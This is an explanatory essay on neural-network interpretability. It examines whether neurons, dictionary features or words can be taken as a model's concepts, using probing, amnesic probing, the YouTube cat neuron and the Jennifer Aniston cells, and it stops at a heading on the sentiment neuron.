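# When neurons, dictionary features and words are taken for a model's concepts

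## What neurons, dictionary features, words and concepts are

Interpretability is the study of what a trained neural network has learned and why it produces its outputs. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called weights, which an automatic training procedure adjusts until the outputs are good enough. People design the procedure but don't decide what the individual weights come to stand for, so researchers have to examine the trained network to find out. They often end up claiming that one small component is the network's concept of something, such as a dog's head or the colour blue.

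In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) made a similar claim about InceptionV1, a network that recognises objects in photographs. They believe one of its units detects dog heads, whichever way the animal faces. Their evidence included an image that an optimisation program generated to excite the unit as much as possible, and ordinary photographs that excited it strongly.

A claim of the form "unit u is the model's concept C" has four parts. The unit is a component that an engineer can identify by its layer and number, whether or not anyone has named it. The evidence is a record of what the unit did on a chosen set of inputs. The label is an English phrase, such as "dog head", that a person or program attached after examining the evidence. The concept is supposed to belong to the network itself, as part of how it distinguishes things and determines what it does next. Attaching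 the label is a separate step from finding the unit. *Concept-Based Explanations in Computer Vision* (2024) notes that even when a method groups a network's internal responses without human guidance, someone still has to go through the groups and name them by hand. Establishing that the network has the concept takes further work, which is easy to skip because the label and the concept share a name.

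### The parts of a network

A network computes in stages called layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers and produces another list, whose numbers are called activations. A neuron is the part of a layer that produces one activation. It multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds up the results and a constant, and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function. A common choice is ReLU, which replaces negative sums with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Once training has fixed the weights, only the activation changes from one input to the next. Researchers say a neuron "fires" on an input when its activation is large and positive.

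Convolutional networks, a standard design for images, apply the same neuron at every position in the picture. This produces a grid of activations called a channel, and "neuron" usually means the whole channel in these networks. Because each activation has a location, a researcher can check both whether the channel was active and where in the photograph.

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and its output is a score for every token in its vocabulary as a candidate for the next place in the text. The dominant design is the transformer. For each token in the text a transformer keeps a running vector, a list of d numbers, and each layer reads that vector, computes something from it and adds the result back in. Researchers call this running vector the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field,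 write one layer as two additions, which in simplified notation are:

h′ = h + Attn(h)

h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

Here h is the incoming vector. Attn, the attention block, brings in information from other positions in the text, while the MLP (multilayer perceptron) block works on each position separately. Because each layer only adds to the vector, the vector at any depth equals the token's initial encoding plus the outputs of all earlier blocks. A language model's neurons are in the MLP blocks, which expand h′ into a longer list, apply the nonlinear function to each entry and compress the list back to d numbers.

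The activations at one point in a network form a vector. A direction in the space of such vectors is a weighted mix of the coordinates, for example 0.6 of the first neuron plus 0.8 of the second. The amount of this mix in a vector is a single number, like a neuron's activation, so a direction can have a label just as a neuron can. A neuron is the special case in which one weight is 1 and all the others are 0.

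*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) still gives a reason to treat neurons separately. The nonlinear function acts on each neuron's sum by itself, which makes these coordinates different from any other mix and may encourage training to line up what the network stores with them. The residual stream, as Barez and colleagues note, has no such operation. An engineer could rotate all its coordinates and undo the rotation in the weights that follow, and the model would behave identically even though coordinate 7 meant something else. Elhage and colleagues therefore use "neuron" only for coordinates that the architecture singles out.

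Two tools provide more things to label. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small, separately trained network that rebuilds a model's activations from a few entries in a large learned dictionary. Each entry, with its activation rule and direction, is a dictionary feature. A vocabulary projection multiplies an internal vector by the model's output matrix to find which tokens score highest.

Papers define "feature" differently. For Olah and colleagues, a feature is a number that depends on the input, in practice a direction and often a single neuron. Elhage and colleagues considered three working definitions without firmly committing to any. Barez and colleagues define a feature as a structure in activation space that corresponds to a concept, meaning that it predicts the concept's presence and affects the related behaviour. So "we found a feature for C" may be a measurement in one paper and the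 conclusion of an argument in another.

### What "concept" can mean

Philosophers and psychologists disagree about what concepts are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists the main options as mental representations, abilities and Fregean senses (roughly, ways of thinking of a thing). Georges Rey, in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (1998), attributes much of the disagreement to differences between disciplines. Psychologists tend to use the word for representations inside the head, and logicians for sets of real and possible objects. Philosophers of mind have proposed properties, rules of inference and capacities to discriminate, among other things.

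Interpretability researchers don't need to settle most of that dispute, but they do need the distinction between a concept's extension and its intension. The extension is the set of cases the concept applies to, and the intension is the set of properties a thing must have to be one of those cases. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (Freiesleben, 2023) gives an example of each. One can define "metro" extensionally by pointing to every metro system on earth, or "tree" intensionally by listing conditions such as having a stem, growing roots and being made of wood.

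The difference matters because two rules can pick out the same cases in a given collection. In another of his examples, basketballs are the only orange objects in a set of photographs. "Basketball" and "orange" have the same extension there, so a unit that responds to exactly those photographs fits both labels perfectly. Only new photographs, such as one of a pumpkin or a grey basketball, could distinguish the two labels.

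A third sense of "concept" concerns how a thinker uses it. Someone who classes an animal as a bird can infer that it may well fly off, and can act on that inference. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science counts only representations that can figure in deliberate thought as concepts. It argues that the ability to sort things is not enough, because English speakers hear a sharp categorical difference between the sounds /r/ and /l/ without needing a representation of /r/ that they could use in deliberate thought. It also distinguishes what a concept refers to from what people apply it to, since people often misapply concepts. A list of the inputs on which a unit fires is a list of applications, so it does not by itself establish what the unit refers to, if anything.

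Freiesleben sets a less demanding standard than deliberate conscious thought, and it suits image classifiers better. He describes what concepts do rather than what they are. A concept has an abstractional role, which is to sort objects into those it applies to and those it doesn't. Anyone who has learned the concept can do this with reasonable competence. It also has a functional role, which is to enable whoever has it to perform certain tasks. For example, a child has learned addition if she can solve moderately hard sums she has never seen before. Learning comes in degrees, so she may be able to add positive numbers but not negative ones.

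He calls a concept human if at least one person uses it and can communicate effectively about it. The set of human concepts changes over time; nobody had the concept of a smartphone a century ago. A network may also rely on categories outside this set. Freiesleben suggests that some typical texture might predict sweaters very reliably, even though people never use it because they have easier cues. Barez and colleagues also allow for such categories, defining a concept as a reusable unit of information that stays identifiable across contexts, whether or not it has a natural description in human terms. But labels come from human vocabulary. If a network's category has no human counterpart, the person labelling it will tend to choose the nearest available word, and readers won't be able to tell from the label that the match is only approximate.

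### Why activating examples test only the sorting

The usual way to label a unit is to run the network on many inputs, collect those that activate the unit most, and describe what they have in common. This procedure only shows which inputs go with high activation, so it can support a claim about the first of Freiesleben's roles. It can't support a claim about the second, because it doesn't examine what later layers do with the activation or test what happens when the activation is changed. A unit could separate dog photographs from the rest very well and still have no effect on any output.

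In image networks, a researcher can compare the region where a channel is active with the region a person outlined as "dog" by dividing the area of their overlap by the area of their union (intersection over union, or IoU). Even a high score shows only that the channel responds in the right places. Testing whether the classifier would get worse at recognising dogs without the channel takes a separate experiment. Freiesleben holds that a unit represents a concept only if it passes both sorts of test.

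Top examples only partly support even the sorting claim, because they leave out inputs that activate the unit moderately and any dogs that don't activate it. Freiesleben stresses a further weakness of images that a program has optimised to activate a unit. These images vary a good deal with the program's starting point and objective, and a person then has to decide what the strange result depicts, usually with a human concept already in mind.

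Labels can rest on more than photographs. For InceptionV1's curve detectors, a family of units in an early layer, Olah and colleagues also examined the incoming weights, which implement a recognisable procedure for finding curves, and checked that the later neurons that use these units respond to circles, spirals and similar shapes. Both checks give evidence about the units' function. Olah and colleagues also concede that researchers lack clear language for the difference between "a texture detector highly correlated with an object" and "an object detector", and the difference is easy to miss if the only evidence is a page of photographs.

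### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

Many neurons can't be described by a single label. Neuron 4e:55 in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Olah and colleagues rejected the idea that it responds to something subtle that cats and cars share, because images optimised to activate it show eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts as distinct things. Language models have such neurons too. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) illustrates this with a neuron that fires for city names in some contexts and for personal names, date formats or code fragments in others.

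Such neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several things that the observer's vocabulary counts as unrelated. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) rightly includes "unrelated" in its definition, since a dog-head detector that responds to heads facing left and heads facing right also has two kinds of trigger but isn't puzzling. The term is a little unfortunate, because linguists use "polysemy" for a word whose meanings are closely related, such as "school" for a building or an institution. Neuron 4e:55 is more like "bank", which can mean a place for money or the side of a river, and linguists call that homonymy. Barez and colleagues' definition also requires that changing the neuron's activation influences behaviour connected with each of the concepts.

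Superposition is one explanation of why polysemantic neurons exist. It is the hypothesis that a network stores more features (here, properties of the input that it represents) than it has neurons, along overlapping directions. This is possible because a space of n dimensions has room for only n mutually perpendicular directions, but for exponentially many that are almost perpendicular. When directions overlap, one active feature looks like a faint presence of others, but if each feature is rare, they seldom occur together and the nonlinear function can filter out some of the noise. Olah and colleagues used the term for something they saw in InceptionV1, where one layer has a neuron for cars and the next spreads the car information over neurons that seem mainly to detect dogs. Elhage and colleagues then produced superposition on purpose, in small networks that had to represent more artificial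 features than they had dimensions. When the features were nearly always present, a network stored only the most important ones, as many as it had dimensions. When the features were rarer, it also stored extra ones along overlapping directions.

If a layer holds more features than neurons, some neurons have to take part in several features. But neurons can also take part in several features when the layer has enough neurons for all of them. For example, a layer that helps to multiply two numbers, x and y, can use the identity xy = ((x + y)² − (x − y)²)/4, which calls for neurons that respond to x + y and to x − y. A researcher who varied x and y one at a time would find a neuron that responds to both and might call it polysemantic, although the layer has only two quantities to store and enough room for them. *Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works* (2024) summarises a different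 cause, found by Lecomte and colleagues. The random values from which training starts can leave some neurons polysemantic even when there are more neurons than features. Barez and colleagues therefore class superposition in large language models as a hypothesis that polysemantic neurons do not prove.

The cause affects what a researcher should do next. Under superposition, a direction that isn't aligned with any single neuron may match a human concept cleanly, so it makes sense to look for it with an SAE. But a neuron that computes x + y already computes one simple function, and the problem is that the researcher's list of descriptions doesn't include it.

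### Three substitutions

The claim "unit u is the model's concept C" has three main versions, which differ in what they take the concept to be. In the oldest, it is a neuron. Olah and colleagues defend a form of this version. Thousands of hours of study led them to believe that neurons, or in some cases other directions, are typically understandable. Freiesleben reviewed much of the published evidence and concluded that networks probably do not represent human concepts in single units.

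Other researchers use dictionary features instead of neurons. This partly solves the problem of polysemantic neurons, but the features come from a second network, so they depend on how large researchers make that network and how they train it.

Researchers also substitute words for concepts when they interpret a vector by the tokens most strongly associated with it, or when they draw up a concept list, a set of words or phrases chosen in advance to explain a model. But "bank" is one word for two concepts, and, according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, people seem to have concepts they have no word for.

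## Detecting, using and representing a concept

A researcher who calls something "the dog unit" may mean that it detects dogs, that the network uses it to deal with dogs, or that it represents dogs. These claims differ in strength, and good evidence for one may be irrelevant to another.

A unit detects a concept C if its activation separates cases of C from other cases. Showing this requires measuring both recall, the share of C cases on which the unit fires, and precision, the share of its firings that occur on C cases. Both measurements require labelled inputs, including many without C, in realistic proportions.

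A network uses a unit as information about C if later computation depends on the unit, so that changing its activation changes C-related behaviour. To show this, a researcher has to intervene on the unit and check unrelated behaviour as well as C-related behaviour. If silencing the unit makes a classifier equally bad at recognising dogs, teapots and bridges, the classifier depends on the unit, but not specifically for recognising dogs.

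A unit represents a concept C if it detects C, the network uses it as information about C, and it can therefore be wrong about C. Suppose the unit fires on a photograph of a fox and the classifier outputs "dog". Calling that firing a mistake assumes that the unit represents dogs, because if it were only correlated with dogs, the firing would just be an exception to the correlation.

### Harding's and Freiesleben's criteria

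This definition of representing follows *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (2023), in which Harding takes three conditions that philosophers of cognitive science widely accept and works out how to test them on language models. She applies them to a whole pattern of activations, the set of vectors that one component produces across all the inputs of a task. The pattern must carry information about a property, the system must use that information to perform the task, and it must be possible in principle for a vector to misrepresent the property. She regards these conditions as building blocks for a theory of representation, not as strictly necessary and sufficient.

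The information condition belongs to an older tradition in philosophy. As *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) explains, smoke carries information about fire and a thermometer about temperature. For Fred Dretske, a philosopher in this tradition, carrying information is factive: smoke carries the information that there is a fire only if there is one. Representations can be false, so representing something has to be different from carrying information in his sense. Harding uses a statistical notion that tolerates errors, the mutual information between the property Z and the activations h:

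I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h)

Here H(Z) is the uncertainty about the property before anyone looks at the activations, and H(Z | h) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards.

A correlation still provides no standard by which an activation could be wrong. *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*, a forum post, raises this objection to accounts based on mutual information, arguing that a language model that predicts the next token well does not seem to be misrepresenting anything by its own standards. Harding sets a standard by fixing a task and a measure of output quality in advance. On her account, a vector misrepresents an input if it leads later layers to process that input as though it had a property it lacks.

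She tests for this by repairing the suspected error. In one of her invented examples, the language model BERT wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and a researcher suspects that it has treated "waltzes" as a verb. The researcher changes the activations to indicate a noun, leaving other information as intact as possible. If BERT then gives "grammatical" a higher probability, that supports the suspicion.

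*Representation in large language models* (2025) leaves out the condition about error, arguing that representation and misrepresentation alone explain nothing, and *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) calls the condition redundant for its own purposes. The condition is still worth keeping for labelled units. When a "dog" unit fires on a fox, either the unit is wrong or its label should have been "dog-like animal", and a researcher needs some standard of error to decide which.

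Freiesleben requires a unit to both sort cases of a concept C and play C's functional role, but he sets no condition about error. He tests for the functional role by removing or manipulating the unit. He means representation in the scientific sense, not the mental one. For example, the variable m in Newton's law of gravitation represents mass because increasing it increases the predicted pull. He therefore doesn't start from Dretske's problem of how a mental state can be false, but in practice he and Harding ask for much the same evidence, a correlation plus an intervention.

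Many papers use "representation" much more loosely. Harding points out that in machine learning, any internal state of a network counts as "a representation". "Layer 8 represents part of speech" may then mean only that layer 8 contains information from which someone can decode the part of speech.

### A selective unit can have low precision

Suppose a unit fires on 90% of dog photographs and on 5% of all others. It is 18 times as likely to fire on a dog photograph as on any other, so most people would call it highly selective. Now suppose that dogs appear in 2% of the photographs. A collection of 10,000 then contains 200 dog photographs, and the unit fires on 180 of them. It also fires on 5% of the other 9,800, which makes 490. Its precision is

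180 / (180 + 490) ≈ 0.27

so nearly three quarters of its firings are on something other than a dog. In general, with recall r, false-alarm rate f and base rate p,

precision = rp / (rp + f(1 − p))

The unit's selectivity depends on r and f. Its precision also depends on p, which is a property of the photograph collection. On a set that is half dogs, the same unit's precision rises to 95%. To reach 90% precision when dogs make up 2% of the photographs, its false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.2%. Overall accuracy doesn't help here, because the unit classifies 94.9% of the photographs correctly, while a unit that never fired would classify 98% correctly.

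A page of top examples would hide the 490 false alarms if the strongest activations happened to be on dogs.

The unit can still be useful to the network despite its low precision, because later layers can combine it with other units. If a second unit has the same rates and makes its errors independently, a photograph on which both fire has an 87% chance of showing a dog. "Dog" may therefore poorly describe what either unit's firing means alone, even though both help the network recognise dogs.

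### Probing and control tasks

A researcher can also look for C in a whole layer at once. In probing, the researcher runs the model on labelled inputs, stores the activation vectors, and trains a separate classifier, the probe, to predict the label from the vector. The model's weights stay fixed. Barez and colleagues date the peak of this work to 2016–2019, when researchers used probes to find many properties in language models.

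If the probe does well on new examples, the vectors contain information about the property. The probe's expected cross-entropy can't be lower than H(Z | h), the uncertainty about the property Z that remains once the vector h is known, so a low cross-entropy guarantees a certain amount of mutual information between the two. But the probe also learns, and much of its accuracy may come from what it has memorised from its training labels.

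In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) measured how much a probe could memorise. They probed ELMo, a language model from 2018, for parts of speech, using 45 tags. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag and kept it for every occurrence, so "cat" might always be tagged as an adverb. Grammar doesn't help predict these tags, so a probe has to identify the word and memorise its tag. Hewitt and Liang defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task, which is different from the selectivity of a unit.

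A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% on real parts of speech and 92.8% on random tags, a selectivity (the difference between the two scores) of only 4.5 points. A linear probe, which can only weigh and add the coordinates, scored 97.2% on the real parts of speech but only 71.2% on the random tags, a selectivity of 26 points. Scores on the real task alone don't show how much more the larger probe could memorise.

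The control also complicated a comparison between layers. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but more selective on the second (31.4 points against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity may simply be easier for a probe to decode from the first layer.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that control tasks don't resemble language. In English, "love" can be a noun or a verb, but a control task always gives it the same tag, so the best solution is pure memorisation. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that a probe built from a prompt to the model reached 74.48% on a random-tag control. By that measure it was the least selective probe in the comparison, although another test in the same paper suggested the opposite. The control assumes that the random labels are unrelated to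 the model's vectors, but the labels depend on the identity of the word, which the vectors contain. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes instead measuring how compactly one can encode the labels given the vectors, which accounts for the effort of extraction as well as the accuracy.

These objections concern the design of the control more than the need for one, and researchers still adapt the idea. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict which internal states from a written chain of reasoning will work when researchers patch them into another run. Earlier positions in the chain succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. One of the paper's controls therefore shuffles the labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes at the layers of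 main interest scored higher than this control, which is evidence that they detected more than position.

### Amnesic probing

Even a perfectly selective probe wouldn't show that the model uses the information the probe detects. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested for use by removing the information and measuring the effect on BERT's main task, predicting words.

They trained a linear classifier to predict a property, such as part of speech, from BERT's final vectors. Then they projected the vectors to remove the directions the classifier relied on, and trained a new classifier on what was left. They repeated this until no classifier did appreciably better than always guessing the most common label. Finally, they passed the altered vectors to BERT's word-prediction layer.

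Any deletion might do damage, so Elazar and colleagues also removed the same number of random directions. With nothing removed, BERT predicted about 94% of words correctly, which is high because the words were visible in the input.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word accuracy without the property | Word accuracy without random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse part of speech | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
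| Named-entity label | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |
| Dependency label | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |

Part of speech is the clearest example of a property that BERT uses. Removing it lowered word-prediction accuracy by 32 points, while removing random directions lowered it by about 4. Accuracy recovered fully when the experimenters supplied the correct tags again and retrained the prediction step. Phrase boundaries are the clearest example of information that is available but unused at this point in the network. Probes detected them with accuracy well above the 59% achieved by guessing, yet word prediction improved very slightly when they were removed. Across the six properties in the study, probe accuracy had no significant correlation with how much removing a property harmed word prediction.

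The dependency result is weaker than Elazar and colleagues suggest. Dependency labels describe a word's grammatical relation to another word, such as subject or object, and the procedure deleted 738 of the vector's 768 dimensions to remove information about them. Deleting 738 random dimensions did nearly as much damage, and supplying the labels again brought accuracy back only to 74%, so most of the damage may be unrelated to dependencies.

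The negative result on phrase boundaries also has limits. Elazar and colleagues intervened on BERT's last layer, and they suggest that the model may process the boundaries in earlier layers. When they repeated the experiment with the target words hidden, as in BERT's training, removing the boundaries lowered accuracy by 0.8 points for starts and 1.5 for ends, slightly more than random deletions did. Finding that a model doesn't use a concept in one setting is therefore weak evidence that it doesn't use it in another.

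Harding also requires the damage to match the information removed. Suppose a model continues "the man with the children" with "is" at 99% and "are" at 1%. If an intervention removes information about singular and plural, the two should move towards 50% each. If the model instead switches to "was" at 99% and "were" at 1%, its predictions may be worse, but it still distinguishes singular from plural, so the intervention must have disturbed something else.

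### Hard cases for the definitions

Image classifiers sometimes tell wolves from huskies by the snow in the background, an example Freiesleben cites. A unit that responds to snow in such a classifier might fire on most of the wolf photographs and few of the husky ones, and silencing it might make the classifier worse at recognising wolves. The unit would then pass simple tests of detection and use for "wolf", but the label would still be wrong because the unit represents snow, which the classifier uses as evidence of a wolf. Testing the unit on photographs of huskies in snow and wolves on grass would reveal this.

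Because of such cases, Harding requires an intervention to leave information about other properties roughly unchanged. If researchers cannot separate two properties this way, she allows that it may be indeterminate which one the activations represent.

Redundancy causes the opposite error. Suppose two units both fire on dogs and the next layer takes the larger of their activations. Silencing either one changes nothing, because the other still supplies the signal. An experimenter who silenced them one at a time would conclude that the network uses neither. But silencing both on a picture of a dog would change the output, and so would activating one on a picture without a dog. A fair test of use therefore has to include silencing units in groups and raising activations.

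Sometimes no single unit carries any information about C, but several units together do. Suppose unit A fires at random on half of all inputs, and unit B fires when either A fires or the input is an instance of C, but not both. Each unit fires half the time whether or not C is present, so neither alone helps to predict C. Together they determine it, because C is present exactly when one unit fires and the other doesn't. If C is present in half of the inputs, each unit has zero bits of mutual information with C, and the pair has one bit.

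A linear probe would also miss this concept, since no weighted sum of A and B separates the cases. Only the pair of units should be labelled with the concept. Harding's choice of whole activation patterns can handle this case, as can Freiesleben's definition, which allows a "model part" to be a combination of variables.

The hardest case is knowledge that no activation explicitly represents. The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that a system can compute with more than it explicitly represents. If a chess player applied every rule by looking it up in an inner rulebook, something would still have to apply the rulebook. At some point the system must behave correctly without looking up a rule, and its knowledge of the rule is then tacit in how it works.

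AlphaZero is a chess program that combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations. Researchers can read some judgements about a position from its network. But suppose it chooses move A over move B because a very deep search found better outcomes after A. The program records its choice somewhere, but there may be no unit or direction that stands for the reason, which is spread over thousands of steps of search. A researcher who looked for a "reason A is better" unit and found none would be wrong to conclude that the program doesn't know A is better. The definitions of detecting, using and representing apply to units, so when no unit meets them, the whole system may still have the knowledge in another form. The example also counts against the strong feature hypothesis, which holds that a complete list of features would describe everything a network computes.

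### Whether use is too strict a requirement

One could object that a network may represent things it isn't using. A library catalogue entry is about a book even if nobody has ever asked for that book. BERT's last layer might likewise represent phrase boundaries that the model doesn't use. *Representation in large language models* argues, relatedly, that tying representation to one task makes the resulting claims less general and so less explanatory, though it does not attack the use condition itself.

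The catalogue, however, is there to be consulted, and the entry would guide the search if someone asked for the book. The use condition can allow for this by requiring only that the network would depend on the unit in some task it performs, rather than in every experiment. This version is harder to refute because a researcher can always suggest another task to try, so anyone who relies on it should say which task they have in mind.

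Without the condition, far too many things would count as representations. Hewitt and Liang observe that if a vector preserves everything about the input, a sufficiently powerful probe with enough data can learn any task from it. The raw pixels of a photograph would therefore represent dogs, since a good classifier can extract "dog" from them. Someone who only wants to be alerted when C is present can use a detector with known precision and recall, without claiming that it represents C.

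### Stating the causal quantity

In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers should name the exact quantity their experiment is meant to measure, which statisticians call the estimand. They sort these quantities into association, intervention and counterfactual, the three rungs of a ladder from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Their running example is a language model that refuses harmful requests, where h is the activation vector at one layer and y is whether the model refuses.

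On the rung of association, a researcher tests whether h helps predict refusal (whether p(y | h) differs from p(y)). If it does, this supports "refusal is decodable from this layer", but Joshi and colleagues say it does not support "the model represents refusal here". An earlier layer might encode something else that affects both h and the refusal.

In an intervention, the researcher sets h to a chosen value h̃ and measures p(y | do(h := h̃)), where "do" marks a value imposed from outside. A change in the refusal rate shows that intervening on h affects refusal under the conditions tested. It does not show that this is the only mechanism behind refusal, or that the effect will hold for new kinds of prompt.

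A counterfactual concerns a particular case: if the model complied with a prompt, what change to h would have made it refuse? Counterfactuals are easier to study in a network than in a patient in a drug trial, because a researcher can rerun the same prompt with one activation changed. But Joshi and colleagues note that the answer depends on what else the researcher holds fixed, so finding it requires a model of how the network's parts affect one another.

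Some researchers prefer to judge interpretability by whether it helps on well-chosen practical tasks, without asking what the internal parts stand for. Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a test task carries over to deployment only if the evidence has ruled out other internal explanations that would pass the test but fail in deployment. For example, a monitor built on the wolf classifier's snow unit would work until it was given a photo of a husky in snow.

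In a pilot study, Joshi and colleagues compared the wording of 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers with the methods behind them. About half of the claims could be read as saying more than the method supported. In a typical case, a paper reported a probing result with a verb that suggests a causal role. The count depends on what level of causal claim the researchers assigned to verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates", and they accept that these verbs may just be how the field talks. Because the count measures how the claims could be read, it is not an estimate of how often the underlying findings are wrong.

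## Famous neurons, from the cat neuron to CLIP

A grandmother cell is a hypothetical brain cell that responds to a person's grandmother, whatever she is wearing and wherever she stands, and to nothing else. Such a cell would detect its concept with perfect precision and recall. The neuroscientist Jerry Lettvin introduced the name in 1969. Quian Quiroga's *Gnostic cells in the 21st century* connects the idea with James's pontifical cells, Konorski's gnostic cells and Barlow's cardinal cells, which are similar. Neuroscientists still disagree about whether brains contain any grandmother cells, but the idea has shaped how people interpret findings about single units in brains and artificial networks.

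### The cat neuron

In *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning*, Le, Ranzato and colleagues (2011) asked whether a network could develop something like a grandmother cell from unlabelled pictures. They trained a nine-layer network for three days on 1,000 machines, using one frame from each of 10 million YouTube videos. The network had about a billion weights and was an autoencoder, which means it was trained so that its layers could rebuild their own inputs from sparse activations.

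Le and colleagues looked for face and cat neurons only after training. They assembled 37,000 test images, 13,026 of faces and the rest random pictures from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. For each neuron they tried 20 thresholds, counted any activation above the threshold as "face", and recorded the best accuracy. They repeated the test with 10,000 cat faces and 18,409 other pictures. The best neuron for faces was right 81.7% of the time, and the best for cats 74.8% (74.6% in the paper's summary table, which the figures below follow).

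| Method | Faces | Cat faces |
|---|---|---|
| Answering "no" every time | 64.8% | 64.8% |
| Best neuron before any training | 67.0% | 66.0% |
| Best of 100,000 linear filters | 74.0% | 67.8% |
| Best neuron after training | 81.7% | 74.6% |

The cat neuron did 10 percentage points better than a rule that ignores the picture, which scored 64.8%. Popular retellings, in which a network watched YouTube and discovered cats by itself, usually leave out this baseline and who chose the category. Le and colleagues thought of cats because cats are common on YouTube, collected pictures of them, and then searched the network for the neuron that matched best.

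The scores are somewhat optimistic because the researchers picked the neuron and its threshold on the same images they used to report its accuracy. The cat faces also came from a different collection than the other pictures, so differences in framing between the two sets could have raised a neuron's score. Faces made up less than 3% of the patches that Le and colleagues sampled from their training frames. With so few faces, a detector that is right 82% of the time would probably raise mostly false alarms.

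Still, training did contribute to the neuron's ability to detect faces. When Le and colleagues removed every frame in which a standard program found a face and trained the network again, the best face neuron's accuracy fell to 72.5%. This was slightly below the accuracy of the best linear filter, a patch from a training image used to score test pictures by how closely they match it. The original neuron also kept responding when they resized, shifted or turned the faces in a small test set. At the time, most methods that learned from unlabelled images had produced only detectors for edges and blobs, so a unit that separated faces from other things at all was an advance.

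Le and colleagues concluded that the network had learned "the concept of faces", as well as the concepts of cat faces and human bodies. Their evidence shows a rather weak kind of detection, but not that the network uses what the neurons detect. It is not obvious what use would look like here, since an autoencoder has no output that concerns cats. A researcher could silence the cat neuron and check whether the network then rebuilt cat faces worse than other pictures, but Le and colleagues report no such test. They also turned the network into an object recogniser, which identified 15.8% of images correctly among some 22,000 categories, compared with 13.6% without the training on unlabelled images. But they adjusted the whole network again to do this, so the improvement can't be credited to any one neuron.

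### The Jennifer Aniston cells

A few years earlier, researchers seemed to have found the grandmother cell in a real brain. In *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain*, Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues (2005) recorded from eight epilepsy patients whose doctors had implanted electrodes to find the source of their seizures. In a first session, each patient saw about 94 pictures of famous people, landmarks, animals and objects, some of them chosen after an interview with the patient. For each picture that excited any unit, the researchers later showed three to eight different views of its subject.

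A unit in one patient's hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in memory, became famous for its response to pictures of the actress Jennifer Aniston. The patient saw 87 pictures, seven of which showed her alone. The unit fired on all seven, and barely or not at all on the others. Quian Quiroga and colleagues measured how well it separated the seven from the rest, using the area under a curve that plots hits against false alarms. The unit scored 1.00, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation.

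However, the unit didn't respond to pictures of Aniston with the actor Brad Pitt. The analysis counted those as pictures of something else, so the lack of response improved the unit's score. If the unit's concept is Jennifer Aniston, these were misses. The perfect score applies to a narrower label, something like "Jennifer Aniston by herself".

Another patient had a unit that responded to photographs of the actress Halle Berry, a drawing of her, pictures of her dressed as Catwoman and her written name. These share no simple visual pattern, which is good evidence that the unit responded to her identity rather than to how a picture looked.

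Of 993 recorded units, 132 responded to at least one picture, and 51 of those responded consistently to different views of the same person or thing. Eight of the 51 did so for two people, or for a person and an object. Quian Quiroga and colleagues gave this as one reason not to claim that a single neuron codes for a single thing. They also said they had shown only a tiny part of what a patient could recognise, and that finding effective pictures so quickly suggested that each cell would respond to several.

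A rough calculation shows why finding responsive neurons so quickly counts against grandmother cells. Suppose a person can recognise 10,000 people and things, and each neuron responds to exactly one. A set of 100 pictures of different things would then have a 1% chance of including the one that a given neuron responds to, so about 10 of the study's 993 units should respond, but 132 did. The comparison isn't exact, because the later sessions reused pictures that had already produced responses, the interviews favoured familiar subjects, and about two thirds of the "units" were groups of neurons whose signals couldn't be separated. But a high count would be unsurprising if each neuron responded to several things.

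Later estimates moved further from the idea of one cell per person. According to Discover (2009), Quian Quiroga and his colleagues calculated that about a million neurons in the medial temporal lobe, the region that includes the hippocampus, respond to any given image. He estimated that each neuron can respond to a few dozen of the images a person recognises. Ouellette, in *Finding the concept that is Jennifer Aniston in my brain*, reports a lower guess from Quian Quiroga and his co-author Christof Koch, of 20,000 to 100,000 neurons per concept. The two figures differ by a factor of at least ten, which shows how uncertain they are.

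Popular accounts kept the idea of a single cell. New Scientist ran the headline *Why your brain has a 'Jennifer Aniston cell'* in 2005, and the Science Museum of Virginia's *So no one told you you have a Jennifer Aniston neuron* still describes the discovery as showing that one neuron can hold a concept such as a celebrity.

The researchers only recorded the cells' activity, so they could not show that anything in the brain depended on these particular cells. But one recording is relevant to error, the extra condition for representing a concept. A patient mistook pictures of the Baha'i Temple for the Sydney Opera House, and a small group of neurons in that patient's hippocampus responded to both buildings and to the words "Sydney Opera". The activity matched what the patient believed the building to be. The neurons may have responded to both buildings because their shapes are similar, but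 that would not explain the response to the words. This is a single example, but few studies of artificial units offer anything comparable, because researchers usually have no evidence of how a network identified a picture apart from the outputs they are trying to explain.

### The sentiment neuron

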